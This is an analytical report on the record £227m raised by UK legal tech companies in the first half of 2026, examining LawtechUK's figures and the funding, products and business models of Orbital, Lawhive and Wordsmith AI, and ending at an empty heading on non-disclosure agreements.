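# UK legal tech investment in the first half of 2026: the record £227m

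## What the £227m figure says and who produced it

Legal tech companies founded in the United Kingdom raised a record £227m in the first six months of 2026. The figure comes from the half-yearly *Investment Snapshot* by LawtechUK, a programme that the Ministry of Justice funds to support such companies. Hilborne (2026) reported the main results for the trade news site Legal Futures in *UK legal tech investment on track to exceed £400m in 2026*. The half-year total is 20% higher than the total for all of 2025. Szaniszlo gives that earlier total as £188.8m in *Investment in UK legal tech soars to record high, report finds*. LawtechUK added that the market would pass £400m by the end of 2026 if investment continued at the same pace. In 2025, companies raised far less in the second half of the year than in the first.

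Legal tech, or "lawtech" in most official documents, is software and technology-based services for doing, managing or obtaining legal work. The Ministry of Justice's *MOJ Lawtech Grant Competition Phase III*, a notice inviting bids to run LawtechUK, officially defines it broadly, as technology that "supports, supplements or transforms the delivery of legal services". Its examples include AI tools that help people understand their rights, software that automates routine legal processes, and platforms for settling disputes online. Most of the industry sells to lawyers and businesses, not to the public. When LawtechUK published a report on its Ecosystem Tracker, a database of legal tech companies active in the UK, the Law Gazette noted that the 356 companies then listed were aiming overwhelmingly at business customers.

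### How a funding round works

A company that raises money in a funding round sells part of itself. Suppose the owners of a young company and a group of investors agree that it is worth £40m. The investors then pay the company £10m for new shares. With the added £10m, the company is worth £50m, and the investors own a fifth of it. They have no right to get the money back. They profit only if the shares later become worth more, usually because another company buys the business or it lists on a stock exchange.

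A seed round pays for building a product and finding the first customers. Series A normally follows once there is some evidence that people will buy, and Series B once the company has substantial sales and wants to expand, often abroad. Wordsmith AI, an Edinburgh company, raised $70m in a Series B round from Highland Europe, Index Ventures and others (Scottish Legal News, *Edinburgh-headquartered Wordsmith AI raises $70m*).

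No rule sets how large a round with a given name must be, though. *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding* (Rose, 2026) describes a November 2026 seed round for Alecto, a law firm designed from the start around AI software. Alecto handles conveyancing (the legal work of transferring property from seller to buyer). Its £15m round came too late for the first-half total but was bigger than the average deal in it.

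### Fewer companies, larger deals

LawtechUK counted 17 companies that raised money in the first half of 2026, down from 27 in the first half of 2025. The average deal rose from £4.3m to £13.4m. The 27 companies raised £116.6m in total, according to the Bristol Law Society's *UK lawtech investment surges as government-backed initiative closes the justice gap*, so investment nearly doubled while the number of companies receiving it fell by more than a third.

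Most of that change comes from three companies: Orbital, which makes AI software for property law; Lawhive, a consumer law firm built around AI; and Wordsmith AI, which sells software to company legal departments. Together they raised about £156m, or 69% of the total, an average of £52m each. The other 14 raised about £71m, or roughly £5.1m each, only a little above the £4.3m average of a year earlier. This comparison slightly understates the increase, because the 2025 average still includes that year's biggest deals. Even so, the tripling of the average deal doesn't show a change in what an ordinary legal tech start-up can raise.

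The split by stage supports this. More than £160m was later-stage funding, meaning money for companies that already have a product and substantial sales. The three large deals probably make up nearly all of it. Companies at earlier stages received at most £67m.

Most legal tech companies raised nothing in the first half of 2026. LawtechUK identified 315 UK-founded companies in its figures for 2025, according to Legal Futures' *Investment in UK lawtech hit new record last year*, so about one in nineteen closed a deal. A start-up usually raises money only every year or two, and many of the rest were probably funded by earlier rounds or sales.

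The table compares the first half of 2026 with the full years 2024 and 2025. The 2024 total comes from Legal Futures' *Legal tech investment hits record level in 2025* (2025). The averages for 2024 and 2025 are each year's total divided by the number of companies.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | £140m | £188.8m | £227m |
| Companies funded | 30 | 47 | 17 |
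| Average per company | £4.7m | £4.0m | £13.4m |
| Share going to consumer legal tech | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Raised by companies with female founders | £7.6m | £13.3m | £3.8m |

With only 17 deals, a single large one can greatly change the figures for a region or a type of product. Scotland's share of the money rose from 2.7% in 2024 to 23%, second only to London's 59%, essentially because of Wordsmith AI's $70m deal. At the exchange rate in Law360's *Funding For Legal Tech Sector On Track To Top £400M In 2026*, $70m is about £52m, or 23% of £227m. The North-West of England received 17%, and Wales, Northern Ireland and the other English regions shared the last 1%.

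Conveyancing and real estate attracted £12m in 2024 and more than £60m in the first half of 2026, and funding for what LawtechUK calls knowledge platforms nearly quadrupled. Investors also put more into tools for documents and contracts in those six months than in all of 2024, £107m compared with £94m, although the category's share of investment fell from 67% of £140m to 47% of £227m. LawtechUK must be counting some companies in more than one category, because property, consumer services and documents alone add up to slightly more than the total.

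Companies with female founders raised £3.8m, less than 2% of the total, down from about 7% in 2025. LawtechUK saw a more encouraging long-term trend in the number of female founders.

Funding for all UK technology companies nearly doubled in the same six months, to $15.3bn, and, as in legal tech, went to fewer firms (Young, 2026, *UK tech funding nearly doubles to $15.3bn*). Legal tech made up about 2% of that total. Some of its record therefore probably reflects strong fundraising across UK technology rather than anything specific to the legal market.

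### Who runs LawtechUK

The Ministry of Justice set up LawtechUK in 2019 with £2m, as an arm of Tech Nation, a government-backed network for technology start-ups. According to the Law Gazette, LawtechUK at first concentrated on helping companies that sold new technology, mainly AI, to the legal sector. Tech Nation closed in 2023 after the government withdrew its funding. The Law Gazette reported at the time that, following a competition, the programme would be taken over by CodeBase, an Edinburgh incubator that advises and supports young companies, and Legal Geek, which organises legal technology events. They started on 1 April 2023 with £3m, according to New Law Journal's *MoJ invests £3m into new legal technology consortium* (2023), though the Law Gazette later put the budget for this second phase at £4m.

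On 31 March 2026 the government promised another £4.5m over three years in the Ministry of Justice's announcement *Millions invested to boost UK's position as a global tech leader*. It also gave CodeBase and Legal Geek a seven-month extension, to 31 October 2026. In July the ministry opened a competition for a grant of up to £3.62m to run a third phase from November 2026 to March 2029.

CodeBase won, and now runs LawtechUK without Legal Geek. Rose (2026), in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*, reported on 4 December that the ministry had kept CodeBase and dropped Legal Geek. Rose described the grant as another £3.6m, but it looks like the remainder of the £4.5m. Spread evenly over 36 months, £4.5m is £125,000 a month, and the third phase's 29 months at that rate come to £3.625m.

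The ministry is replacing the programme's advisers as well. Christina Blacklaws, the chair of LawtechUK, headed an advisory panel whose members included Sir Geoffrey Vos and Richard Susskind. In September the ministry began recruiting an advisory board for the third phase. The members are unpaid and will oversee the programme's strategy until March 2029, according to *UK justice ministry recruiting LawtechUK advisory board members* (So, 2026). The ministry wanted some of them to have founded or led legal tech companies. It asked applicants to declare conflicts of interest, but a conflict would not automatically rule anyone out.

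LawtechUK measures an industry that it also exists to promote. Supporting the sector's growth is one of its three objectives, and the ministry listed the same aim first among the objectives of the new grant. Companies can apply to join LawtechUK's Ecosystem Tracker. The staff who built it checked that candidates were active, operated in the UK and had a real focus on legal technology, and they left out consultancies. On the same website, LawtechUK offers to introduce investors to the companies in the database.

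The ministry uses the results to make the case for the programme. Its March announcement of new funding cited LawtechUK's 2025 total of almost £189m, up 35%, as evidence of the sector's success. The 2026 Snapshot also came out at a delicate time, when CodeBase was both helping to run the programme behind the figures and bidding for the next grant. Bids for the third phase had closed on 26 August, and the ministry planned to notify the winner in October.

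None of this is evidence that anyone inflated the £227m. Funding rounds of this size are mostly public, and outsiders can check the large ones against the companies' announcements. LawtechUK's promotional role matters more for how it describes the numbers and what it projects from them. Its earlier report on the Tracker, for example, projected investment of £2.2bn a year by 2026, more than five times the £400m LawtechUK now projects.

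### A maturing market?

LawtechUK's Snapshot says that in the first half of 2026 UK legal tech showed "many of the hallmarks of a mature technology market" for the first time. It lists larger funding rounds, stronger follow-on investment (further money for companies that have raised before), greater regional specialisation, and growing confidence in the market leaders.

Rounds did get larger, and investors did favour a few leaders. The regional claim is much weaker because it depends so heavily on Wordsmith AI. The fall from 27 funded companies to 17 could simply mean that the market is becoming harder for newcomers. To tell whether it does, one would need to know how many companies tried to raise money and failed, which a count of completed deals doesn't show.

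Blacklaws said investment was continuing to break records, but the market's increasing maturity was particularly encouraging. She also welcomed the growing interest in services for consumers, which could improve access to justice. Sarah Sackman, the justice minister, said the government wanted to "build on this momentum" through LawtechUK.

The government's priorities and investors' priorities differ most on access to justice. The government has told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the third phase of LawtechUK will focus on technology that widens access to legal services and helps with unmet legal needs. Rose listed the government's examples: amicable (divorce), Valla (employment disputes), Contend (an AI assistant that explains legal rights and options) and Law Fairy (immigration). None of them is among the three companies that raised most of the money. Consumer legal tech's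 share of investment has grown quickly but is still only 28%.

LawtechUK's most specific claim is that investors remained focused on "technologies that improve existing legal workflows rather than replace them", even though generative AI had dominated the headlines. A workflow is the series of steps in a piece of legal work, such as reading the title documents for a property, noting the problems and writing a report for the buyer. Software that improves this workflow speeds up some of the steps for a lawyer who remains in charge, while software that replaces it would give the buyer the finished report without involving a lawyer's office. LawtechUK's researchers saw a clear gap between what founders were building and what investors were backing.

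The three large deals don't all fit that description equally well. Orbital and Wordsmith AI sell tools to lawyers, who still do the work. Lawhive is itself a law firm and competes with traditional firms for clients, so its investors were backing something closer to replacement, at least from a high-street solicitor's point of view.

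## Orbital: AI for property law

The London company Orbital announced its $60m Series B round on 26 January 2026. The round was worth about £44m, or about a fifth of the record £227m, although LawtechUK may have used a slightly different exchange rate. Brighton Park Capital, a New York fund that invests in growing software and healthcare companies, led the round. One of its partners, Kevin Magan, was to join Orbital's board.

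Some of the other investors come from the property or legal industries. Grosvenor Group, an international property company, was already an Orbital customer. REV is the venture arm of RELX, which owns the legal information company LexisNexis, and JLL Spark belongs to the property services company JLL. Brighton Park Capital's *Orbital raises $60M Series B to automate real estate law with AI* (2026) also lists The LegalTech Fund and Moderne Ventures as new investors, and Outward and Seedcamp as returning ones.

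Will Pearce and Ed Boulle founded the company, long known as Orbital Witness, in 2018. LawNext (2026) put its total funding at $75m, so this deal provided four-fifths of it.

Orbital will spend much of the money on expanding in the United States. It opened a New York office in 2025, and its American team grew from three people to 20 that year. It now plans to double its overall headcount and open more US offices. The whole round counts towards the UK total, wherever Orbital spends it. The deal is good evidence that a UK start-up can attract American capital, but weaker evidence of investment in the British legal market.

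### What a property lawyer checks

Before a buyer commits to a purchase, a lawyer checks the property for problems, a process called due diligence. In England and Wales, the buyer becomes bound when the two sides exchange contracts, and a buyer who discovers a problem after that usually has to accept it.

The lawyer starts with the title, the evidence of who owns the land and what rights and restrictions affect it. HM Land Registry keeps a register entry for each property and a title plan, which maps the property's general extent. The register often refers to older deeds, which the lawyer also has to read. Searches of public records then cover matters such as roads, flooding, contaminated land, old coal mines and whether the owner could have to pay for repairs to the local parish church.

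If tenants occupy the building, the lawyer also reads their leases and any later deeds that changed them. Planning permissions come with conditions the owner must meet.

*Would You Trust an Agent to Buy Your House?* (Morley, 2026) matches each stage of a house purchase to software that Orbital, Morley's employer, has built or is building. *From Launch to 100 Billion Tokens* (Thompson, 2025), by Orbital's chief technology officer, lists the templates the company added for British lawyers in 2025. The table combines the two accounts.

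| Stage | The lawyer's task | Orbital's software |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Learn what the client wants to do with the property | Collects details of the deal from emails |
| Title | Establish who owns the land and what restricts its use | Orders documents, then reads the register and the deeds behind it |
| Searches | Look for problems in public records | Combines the results in one report |
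| Leases | Establish the rent, the dates and each side's duties | Extracts the terms, including later changes, and fills in a report |
| Planning | Check that the owner has met the conditions | Tracks the conditions of each permission |
| Contract | Draft and negotiate | Proposes changes in a Word document |
| Completion | Transfer the money and register the new owner | Checks the application to HM Land Registry |

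Morley doesn't separate finished tools from those still in development, so the table shows the most the software might do. Morley also expects a qualified human to stay in charge of high-stakes work for the foreseeable future. The funding announcement went further, describing a future of "fully automated" legal processes for property.

### Finding a restrictive covenant

Suppose a developer wants to buy a disused garage and build 12 flats on the site. The register lists a 1934 deed that imposed restrictive covenants on part of the land. These are promises not to do certain things with the land, and they can bind later owners as well as the person who made them.

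The lawyer gets a copy of the deed, in which the 1934 buyer promised to build no more than one house on the land edged in blue on an attached plan. This could ruin the project, depending on where the blue line runs. The lawyer compares the old plan with the current title plan, allowing for different scales and for walls that have since disappeared, and finds that the blue land covers the back third of the site, where the developer wants to put eight of the flats.

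The lawyer still has to judge who, if anyone, can now enforce the covenant, and whether the developer should insure against a claim, pay for a release or redesign the building.

Orbital's software can do much of the early work by ordering the documents, finding the covenant and linking its answer to the exact passage. Comparing the plans is harder because, according to Orbital's *Reflections on Building AI for Real Estate Legal* (2026), current AI models still don't reason about boundaries and plans as a property lawyer would. The company therefore combines language models with older image-analysis and geometry software it has developed over several years.

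*Teaching AI to Read Property Boundaries* (Vasilcoi, 2026) explains the geometry for American documents, which often describe a boundary in words. A typical instruction is to start at an oak tree and go 200 feet "North 45° 30' East", which means 45.5 degrees east of due north. That line ends about 143 feet east of the tree (200 × sin 45.5°) and about 140 feet north of it (200 × cos 45.5°). The software can draw the whole plot by repeating the calculation for each side.

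A language model splits the description into parts and plans how to combine them, for example by joining two plots and cutting out a strip that the seller has already sold. Separate AI agents (language models that can use tools and choose their next step) then work out the shape of each part. Ordinary geometry software joins and subtracts the shapes, and automatic checks look for impossible results. If the system can't interpret one part, it returns the others and reports the failure.

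Another Orbital tool, the Property Visualizer, draws such boundaries on a map, together with features such as rights of way. The agent then takes a screenshot of the map and examines it as part of its reasoning. Thompson lists this tool among the company's American features. The method doesn't transfer directly to English title plans, which are drawings rather than lists of directions and distances. In the garage example, a careful lawyer would still compare the two plans.

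### How Orbital builds and checks the software

Orbital's first agent product, Orbital Copilot, went on sale in early 2024, and one of its main uses is producing lease reports. In the conference talk *Buy Now, Maybe Pay Later*, Thompson (2025) demonstrated this with a deed and a lease of about 100 pages. The software turned the scanned pages into text and divided the report into small questions, such as the date of the lease and the current rent. It answered each question separately and linked to the source. A lawyer could then check the answers and download the report as a Word file.

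Even a simple question can require several documents. In an earlier demonstration, the software had to find a property's current rent, which a 2016 deed had changed from the amount in the 2008 lease. A program that read only the lease would have quoted it accurately but given the old rent.

Orbital relies mainly on prompts, which are written instructions to general AI models, and much less on training its own models. Former property lawyers had written well over 1,000 prompts by June 2025. When a customer reports a mistake, one of these former lawyers can rewrite the prompt, which sometimes fixes the problem for every user within hours.

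In the same talk, Thompson described the company's approach to testing as "vibes over evals". Experts tried a new version and judged whether it seemed better, sometimes recording problems in spreadsheets, but Orbital had no comprehensive set of tests. Thompson doubted that anyone could cover every unusual case at a reasonable cost.

Six months later, Orbital's *Real World, Blind Evals* (2025) described a more systematic method. Staff, including legal specialists, score answers from several models on legal correctness, completeness, clarity and other criteria, without knowing which model produced which answer. Other AI models also score the answers, and people check those scores. Orbital rejects any model that invents clauses or citations, or that guesses when a document doesn't contain the answer, but it accepts that some of these errors will still reach customers.

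This is a sensible method, but Orbital published no scores with it. A property lawyer would most want to know how often the software misses something important. Links to sources make it easy to check the covenants the software found, but they don't reveal any it overlooked. Customer feedback has the same weakness, because customers can report only the mistakes they notice.

### Usage and time savings

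Orbital says it supported 200,000 property transactions in Britain and the United States in 2025 and has more than 5,000 users. Thompson told Geek Law Blog that its customers include the law firms Clifford Chance, Seyfarth Shaw and Vinson & Elkins. Four weeks before the funding announcement, Thompson had put the number of transactions at over 150,000 a year and said that Orbital products handled more than 6% of residential conveyancing in the UK.

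Thompson also wrote that the company reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents a year. That is fewer than seven per transaction, while a commercial deal can involve hundreds. Most of the transactions are therefore probably home sales or other small jobs, and the total number of transactions is a poor guide to how many large deals depend on the software.

In July, *No Agent Left Behind* (Vasilcoi, 2026) reported that the number of documents passing through Orbital's agent system had risen from about 4,000 to about 30,000 a week in six months. Orbital rebuilt much of that system in the same period. Its engineers ran the new version alongside the old one on real customer work, hiding the new results from users. They had an AI model compare the two versions' answers, which tested whether the answers agreed but not whether they were correct.

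In June 2025 Thompson described annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) only as "multiple seven figures", which implies at least a few million pounds or dollars. Investors who put in $60m seven months later were paying mostly for future growth.

The best-known claim about the product, that it saves lawyers 70% of their time, comes from *We built an AI Assistant, Orbital Copilot* (Thompson, 2024). Orbital tested the software with UK law firms on real client work and found that it cut the time for a full lease report by "up to 70%". These reports normally take from two hours to more than ten, so a ten-hour report would take three hours at best.

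Thompson didn't give the number of reports, the average saving or the number of errors. The result is almost three years old, and the software and the models behind it have changed since. Microsoft's *Orbital Witness revolutionises the legal tech sector* (2024) later dropped the words "up to" from the claim and applied the 70% to property due diligence in general. Microsoft supplies Orbital with access to AI models and was promoting that service.

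The international law firm BCLP spent two months designing its own lease reporting tool with Orbital and then introduced it. This is some evidence that lawyers find the product useful, since a firm would be unlikely to adopt software that saved no time. But the evidence is not fully independent, because BCLP was Orbital's design partner, and adoption alone doesn't show how well the tool works.

### Why investors chose property

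Property law suits this kind of software unusually well. Every purchase involves similar documents and questions, so a good prompt for finding a break clause (a right to end a lease early) can be reused thousands of times. Much of the work is reading, which is slow and expensive when people do it. Mistakes are costly, so firms have reason to pay for a specialist product and to keep a lawyer checking the results.

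Conveyancers are also short of time. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which regulates specialist property lawyers, is trying to attract 2,000 more trainees by 2030, according to Legal Futures' *Regulator calls for 2,000 more conveyancing lawyers* (2026). An experienced conveyancer complained in Legal Futures' *Conveyancing's consistency problem is about pressure, not skills* (2026) that conveyancers now have 20 or 30 plates to keep spinning, up from 10 or 12, and far less room for error.

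The government's planned changes to home buying may also encourage firms to invest. Rose (2026), in *Conveyancers "can see path" to home-buying reform*, reported strong support for the changes among conveyancers, estate agents and lenders, many of whom felt able to start planning. This came months after Orbital's January round and mainly concerns home sales, so it helps explain demand for such software more than investors' decision to back the company.

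Orbital told investors that the market is worth $140bn, a figure the announcement doesn't break down, and that general legal AI products serve property lawyers badly. The second claim is plausible as long as general models struggle with plans and old scanned deeds. But Orbital also designs its products on the assumption that those models will keep improving. If they learn to read a plan as well as a lawyer does, Orbital's software will get better, but it will also be much easier for competitors to copy.

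Most of the growth in property technology investment came from Orbital's £44m deal, which accounted for up to 73% of the £60m or more that went to conveyancing and real estate in the first half of 2026. Without Orbital, the category would still have received at least £16m in six months, a third more than the £12m it received in 2024. Alecto's November round will add to the total for the second half.

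## Lawhive: a consumer law firm built around AI

Lawhive, unlike Orbital, does the legal work itself. The London company handles divorces, house purchases, disputes with landlords and similar matters for individuals and small businesses. On 5 February 2026 it announced a $60m Series B round led by Mitch Rales, co-founder of the American science and technology group Danaher. Legal Futures put the sum at £44m, so Lawhive's round, like Orbital's, made up about a fifth of the £227m.

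The round came 14 months after a $40m Series A in December 2024, whose investors included GV (formerly Google Ventures), TQ Ventures and the footballers Harry Maguire and Reece James. Lawhive's *We're forging a new era of legal services*, a page for law firms that might join the group, gives a valuation of $685m. The Series B investors therefore bought 8–9% of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes their investment.

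Pierre Proner, the chief executive, put Lawhive's annual revenue at more than $35m, seven times the level a year earlier, according to *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm* (Kahn, 2026). Global Legal Post's *UK New Law start-up Lawhive secures fresh funding for US expansion* describes this revenue as "annualised", which usually means a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. If annualised revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $5m to $35m, Lawhive actually took in only about $15m over those 12 months.

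Lawhive has also called the $35m "annual recurring revenue" (ARR). The term suits software subscriptions better than legal fees, because few clients need services such as divorce every year.

### From selling software to practising law

The founders got the idea when an airline cancelled their flights from Dubai during the Covid pandemic and refused a refund. High-street law firms told them just reviewing the case would cost more than all three tickets, Proner recalled in *Pierre Proner*, an interview published by the investor GV.

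Lawhive first tried to sell automation software to small law firms, but many were reluctant to buy. Proner told Kahn that lawyers worried about justifying their fees if they spent less time on each case, even though many already charged fixed fees. Lawhive decided to become a law firm instead. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved it in 2023, according to Legaltech Hub's *The Law Firm Rebooted*.

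Lawhive's lawyers are mostly self-employed consultants. Under this "fee-share" model, the lawyer keeps an agreed part of each fee, and the firm takes the rest in return for insurance, administration and regulatory cover. The model is older than Lawhive and works without much AI. Keystone Law, a larger fee-share firm listed on the London stock market, increased its half-year revenue by 23% and its profit before tax by 31% (Rose, 2026, *Listed law firm issues special dividend on back of strong results*).

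Artificial Lawyer's *ALSP Lawhive Buys Woodstock As SMB Market Evolves* (2025) was sceptical of Lawhive's pitch as a legal AI company and classed it as an alternative legal service provider, a business that does legal work outside the traditional law firm model. Lawhive replies that it uses AI in both its legal work and its back office, and that most of its lawyers use its AI assistant, Lawrence, every day. The label matters to investors because they valued Lawhive at nearly 20 times its annualised revenue, which is hard to justify unless the software makes it much more profitable than an ordinary fee-share firm.

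### An uncontested divorce

Suppose a couple in Leeds agree to divorce. They own a flat, and the husband has a workplace pension. The wife describes the situation on Lawhive's website, where AI agents collect the details and assess whether one of the firm's lawyers can help. Lawyers don't usually earn fees for this stage, so automating it reduces their unpaid work.

Lawhive then offers her a fixed price. Lawhive's *Find a solicitor in 5 minutes* promises to beat any law firm's quote by at least 10%. If she accepts, the company checks her identity, runs anti-money-laundering checks and passes the case to a lawyer. The AI prepares the divorce application, and the lawyer reviews it before it goes to court. Proner told Kahn that the technology allows "almost full autonomy" for routine work like this.

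But the application is the easy part, because a divorce in England and Wales doesn't by itself end the couple's financial claims on each other. To end those claims, they need a court order covering the flat and the pension. A lawyer who checked only that the form was correct could leave the wife exposed to a claim years after the divorce. Proner says the AI plays a more supportive role in complex disputes, but someone first has to notice that a simple-looking case is complex.

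The wife also needs to know who is responsible for the advice. Her enquiry goes to Lawhive Ltd, which is not a law firm and gives no legal advice. The legal work comes from its affiliate, Lawhive Legal Ltd, which the SRA regulates, or from a partner firm. The firm she instructs is responsible for the work, even if software drafted all of it. Lawhive's *Practise the way you want*, a page for lawyers, offers consultants £3m of professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims when a lawyer's mistake costs a client money.

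Judges in several cases have criticised or fined lawyers whose court documents cited cases that AI had made up. Proner says Lawhive's system flags uncertain output for a person to check. That won't catch mistakes in output the system rates as certain, so the lawyer still has to check the rest.

### What fees do to margins and risk

A pound of legal fees is usually worth less to an investor than a pound of software subscriptions, because a law firm has to pay a lawyer for each new case, while a software company can sell the same product to another customer at little extra cost. As an illustration, suppose each takes in £1,000. The software company might spend £200 on computing and customer support and keep £800, while a fee-share firm might pay £700 to the lawyer and keep £300.

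Lawhive can profit from efficiency gains that a software seller would have to share with its customers. Proner says tasks such as invoicing and taking on clients account for up to 70% of costs at many small law firms. When a case has a fixed price, the time its software saves becomes profit for Lawhive, higher pay for the lawyer or a lower price for the client. If the case takes longer than expected, the lawyer or the firm bears the cost.

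Lawhive also takes on risks that software companies mostly avoid. It holds clients' money, answers to a regulator and can face negligence claims. It pays its lawyers on the day they bill, which may be before the client has paid.

Proner told GV that Lawhive's prices are roughly 30% lower and that its lawyers earn about 2.8 times as much on average. At 70% of the usual price, a lawyer who keeps the same share of each fee would have to handle about four times as many cases to earn that much (2.8 ÷ 0.7 = 4).

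The revenue figures make that average doubtful. Kahn reported that about 500 lawyers worked through Lawhive, so $35m in revenue comes to $70,000 each, before Lawhive takes its share. If that were 2.8 times normal earnings, a traditional consumer lawyer would make at most $25,000 a year. Many of the 500 probably do only part of their work through Lawhive. Kahn wrote that they earn "as much as" 2.8 times more, which is easier to believe.

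Heavy caseloads could leave lawyers with less time to talk to clients, and some clients have complained about poor communication. ReviewSolicitors' *Lawhive Legal Ltd* shows six reviews from January to July 2025, averaging 2.2 out of 5. Two clients praised prompt, friendly lawyers. The other four gave the lowest rating, and three of them described slow progress or silence after they had paid. One had waited more than five months for what they considered a straightforward property purchase. Six reviews are far too few to judge a firm with thousands of clients, and unhappy clients may be more likely to post. Lawhive also publishes favourable reviews that it selected for its own site.

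### How investors can own a law firm

Lawhive's investors can profit from legal fees because it owns alternative business structures, which are regulated law firms that non-lawyers may own or invest in. The Legal Services Act 2007 allowed these firms in England and Wales, and regulators issued the first licences in 2011. Each firm must have a lawyer in charge of legal compliance and someone in charge of its finances, both approved by the regulator.

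Most American states still bar non-lawyers from owning law firms. The Arizona Supreme Court abolished its ban, effective January 2021, partly to widen consumers' access to justice, according to the ABA Journal. A committee reviews each licence application before the court decides. Each licensed firm must name a compliance lawyer, as the State Bar of Arizona's *A Best Practices Guide for the Compliance Lawyer* explains.

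Lawhive entered this market by buying Singular Law, one of the first firms to get an Arizona licence. Allen Rodriguez, who helped start Singular, is now a Lawhive vice-president. Crispin Passmore, who led the liberalisation of the legal market at the SRA and later advised Arizona on its reform, advises Lawhive on regulation.

The Arizona licence doesn't make Lawhive a law firm in the other states where it operates. In those states, its Arizona subsidiary, Lawhive Legal US, works with local lawyers, according to Lawhive's *Terms of Use*. The client signs an agreement with the subsidiary and any local lawyer, who are responsible for the advice. The American parent company describes itself as a technology company, not a law firm. Lawhive includes its partnerships with local lawyers when it says it operates in 35 states.

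Opponents of outside ownership fear that investors will push lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. Lawhive's lawyers have the same professional duties as any others, which gives clients some protection. In Bloomberg Government's *Nonlawyer-Owned Firms Fill Consumer Justice Gaps Left by Big Law* (2026), the head of another Arizona firm defended the system but acknowledged that supporters and opponents were promoting rival bills across the country. Lawhive's growth depends on other states continuing to let their lawyers work with an Arizona firm that has outside investors.

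### How much growth Lawhive bought

In September 2025 Lawhive bought Woodstock Legal Services, a fee-share firm in Poole with about 50 consultants. Proner was already claiming that Lawhive's revenue had grown sevenfold over the previous 12 months, according to Legal Futures' *Acquisition and US ABS first for Lawhive after footballers invest*. Woodstock can't have contributed much to that growth.

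Lawhive's headcount also suggests that its existing business grew. Legal Futures reported in *‘Big Four’ fee-share firms become ‘Big Five’ with Lawhive* that the legal analytics company Codex Edge counted 421 Lawhive lawyers in the UK after a net increase of 229 in 2025, the largest of any law firm. The count excludes Woodstock, so Lawhive more than doubled its number of UK lawyers without it. Just over a quarter of the recruits came from other fee-share firms. Codex Edge warned that comparisons are difficult because few Lawhive lawyers have visible profiles.

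Woodstock's share of revenue is less certain. If its 50 lawyers each brought in as much as the rest of the roughly 500, they supplied about a tenth of the $35m, and revenue would still have grown a little more than sixfold without them. The estimate is rough, but Woodstock's lawyers would each have to bring in far more than the rest to explain most of the growth.

Lawhive says Woodstock's revenue tripled in the first year after the purchase and grew 3.5 times in 18 months. The deal is less than 15 months old, so the 18 months must include some months before it. Lawhive can also send its own enquiries to Woodstock, so part of the increase may be work the group would have had anyway.

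Acquisitions will probably matter more from now on. Lawhive has hired a team to buy American firms in family law, immigration, property, civil litigation and intellectual property, according to LegalTechTalk's *Lawhive expands US footprint with New York opening*. Proner wanted annual revenue to grow another five to seven times in 2026, to between $175m and $245m. A company page written after the New York opening puts revenue at just over $40m.

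### Consumer funding and unmet legal need

The apparent steady rise in investors' interest in services for the public depends heavily on how LawtechUK counted Lawhive in its figures. The table converts Hilborne's reported consumer shares into pounds and lists them beside Lawhive's funding rounds, which are converted approximately from dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
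| Consumer share of investment | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Consumer investment | £11m | £38m | £64m |
| Lawhive rounds announced | £9.5m seed, £30m Series A | None | £44m Series B |

Lawhive's two rounds in 2024 came to more than three times the £11m that LawtechUK recorded for all consumer companies that year. LawtechUK may have counted the December 2024 Series A in 2025, or put it in a different category. If it counted the round in 2025, Lawhive probably raised most of the consumer funding in all three periods.

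Moving the Series A back to 2024 would then change the consumer shares from 8%, 20% and 28% to about 24%, 5% and 28%, so they would no longer rise steadily. Without Lawhive, consumer companies raised about £20m in the first half of 2026, or 11% of the remaining investment. That is still well above the roughly £8m they would have raised in all of 2025 on the same assumption, so there may be a real increase, but from a very low base.

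Research for the Legal Services Board and the Law Society found that 38% of adults in England and Wales who had faced a legal issue in the past four years got no legal help. Christina Blacklaws cited this figure in the Law Society Gazette, along with an estimate that 3.6 million adults have unmet legal needs each year. According to the Bristol Law Society, people often went without help because they worried about the cost or didn't understand their rights.

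Lawhive says it helped more than 12,500 people in the UK in a year, about one for every 290 adults with an unmet legal need. Many of those clients would have hired a lawyer anyway. Proner told GV that half of Lawhive's UK users said they could not otherwise have afforded help, which would be about 6,000 people. A 30% discount helps people who can almost afford a solicitor much more than it helps those who have no money to spare or don't realise that a landlord has broken the law.

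Proner estimates that unmet legal need in the United States is worth $1tn a year, five times what consumers there now spend. But people who can't afford a lawyer aren't yet a market, and Lawhive would have to cut its prices much further to reach most of them.

LawtechUK's consumer total includes the full £44m, but Lawhive plans to spend the money mainly on expanding in the United States, according to WSGR, the law firm that advised it on the round. Most of it therefore won't help British consumers directly, though British clients may benefit from better software.

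Some services with far less funding reach people more cheaply. Blacklaws wrote that Contend's AI assistant had helped more than 150,000 people since 2024, and that Valla had helped more than 13,000 with employment tribunal claims. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Lawhive's, because answering a question in a chat is much less work than handling a divorce. Rose noted that Contend and Valla are unregulated. The SRA tells consumers that they get extra protection when a regulated firm provides the technology, and Lawhive's clients have that protection.

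## Wordsmith AI: software for company legal departments

Wordsmith AI sells software to the lawyers companies employ in-house. On 3 June 2026 the Edinburgh company announced a $70m Series B round led by Index Ventures and the London investment firm Highland Europe. UKTN's *Wordsmith secures over £52m to bring legal work back in-house* puts the sum at £52.1m, making the round the largest announced of the three behind the record £227m.

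Index had led Wordsmith's $5m seed round in 2024 and its $25m Series A in June 2025. The Series A valued the company at more than $100m, according to Tech.eu's *Wordsmith AI raises $25M for agentic legaltech* (2025), and Scottish Enterprise, Scotland's public development agency, took part.

In August 2026 Wordsmith added $14m to its Series B. Intact Private Capital led the extension, and FT Ventures also became a shareholder, according to Legal IT Insider's *Wordsmith AI raises $14m extension to their Series B*. The Financial Times was already a customer. The extension came too late to be included in LawtechUK's first-half total.

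Ross McNairn, the chief executive, founded Wordsmith in 2023 with Volodymyr Giginiak and Robbie Falkenthal. He is a former lawyer who moved into software and held senior jobs at the travel companies Skyscanner and TravelPerk. The company plans to grow from 130 employees to about 300 by the end of 2026 and to expand in the United States. Summize sells related software, including to in-house legal teams.

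### How the software handles a non-disclosure agreement

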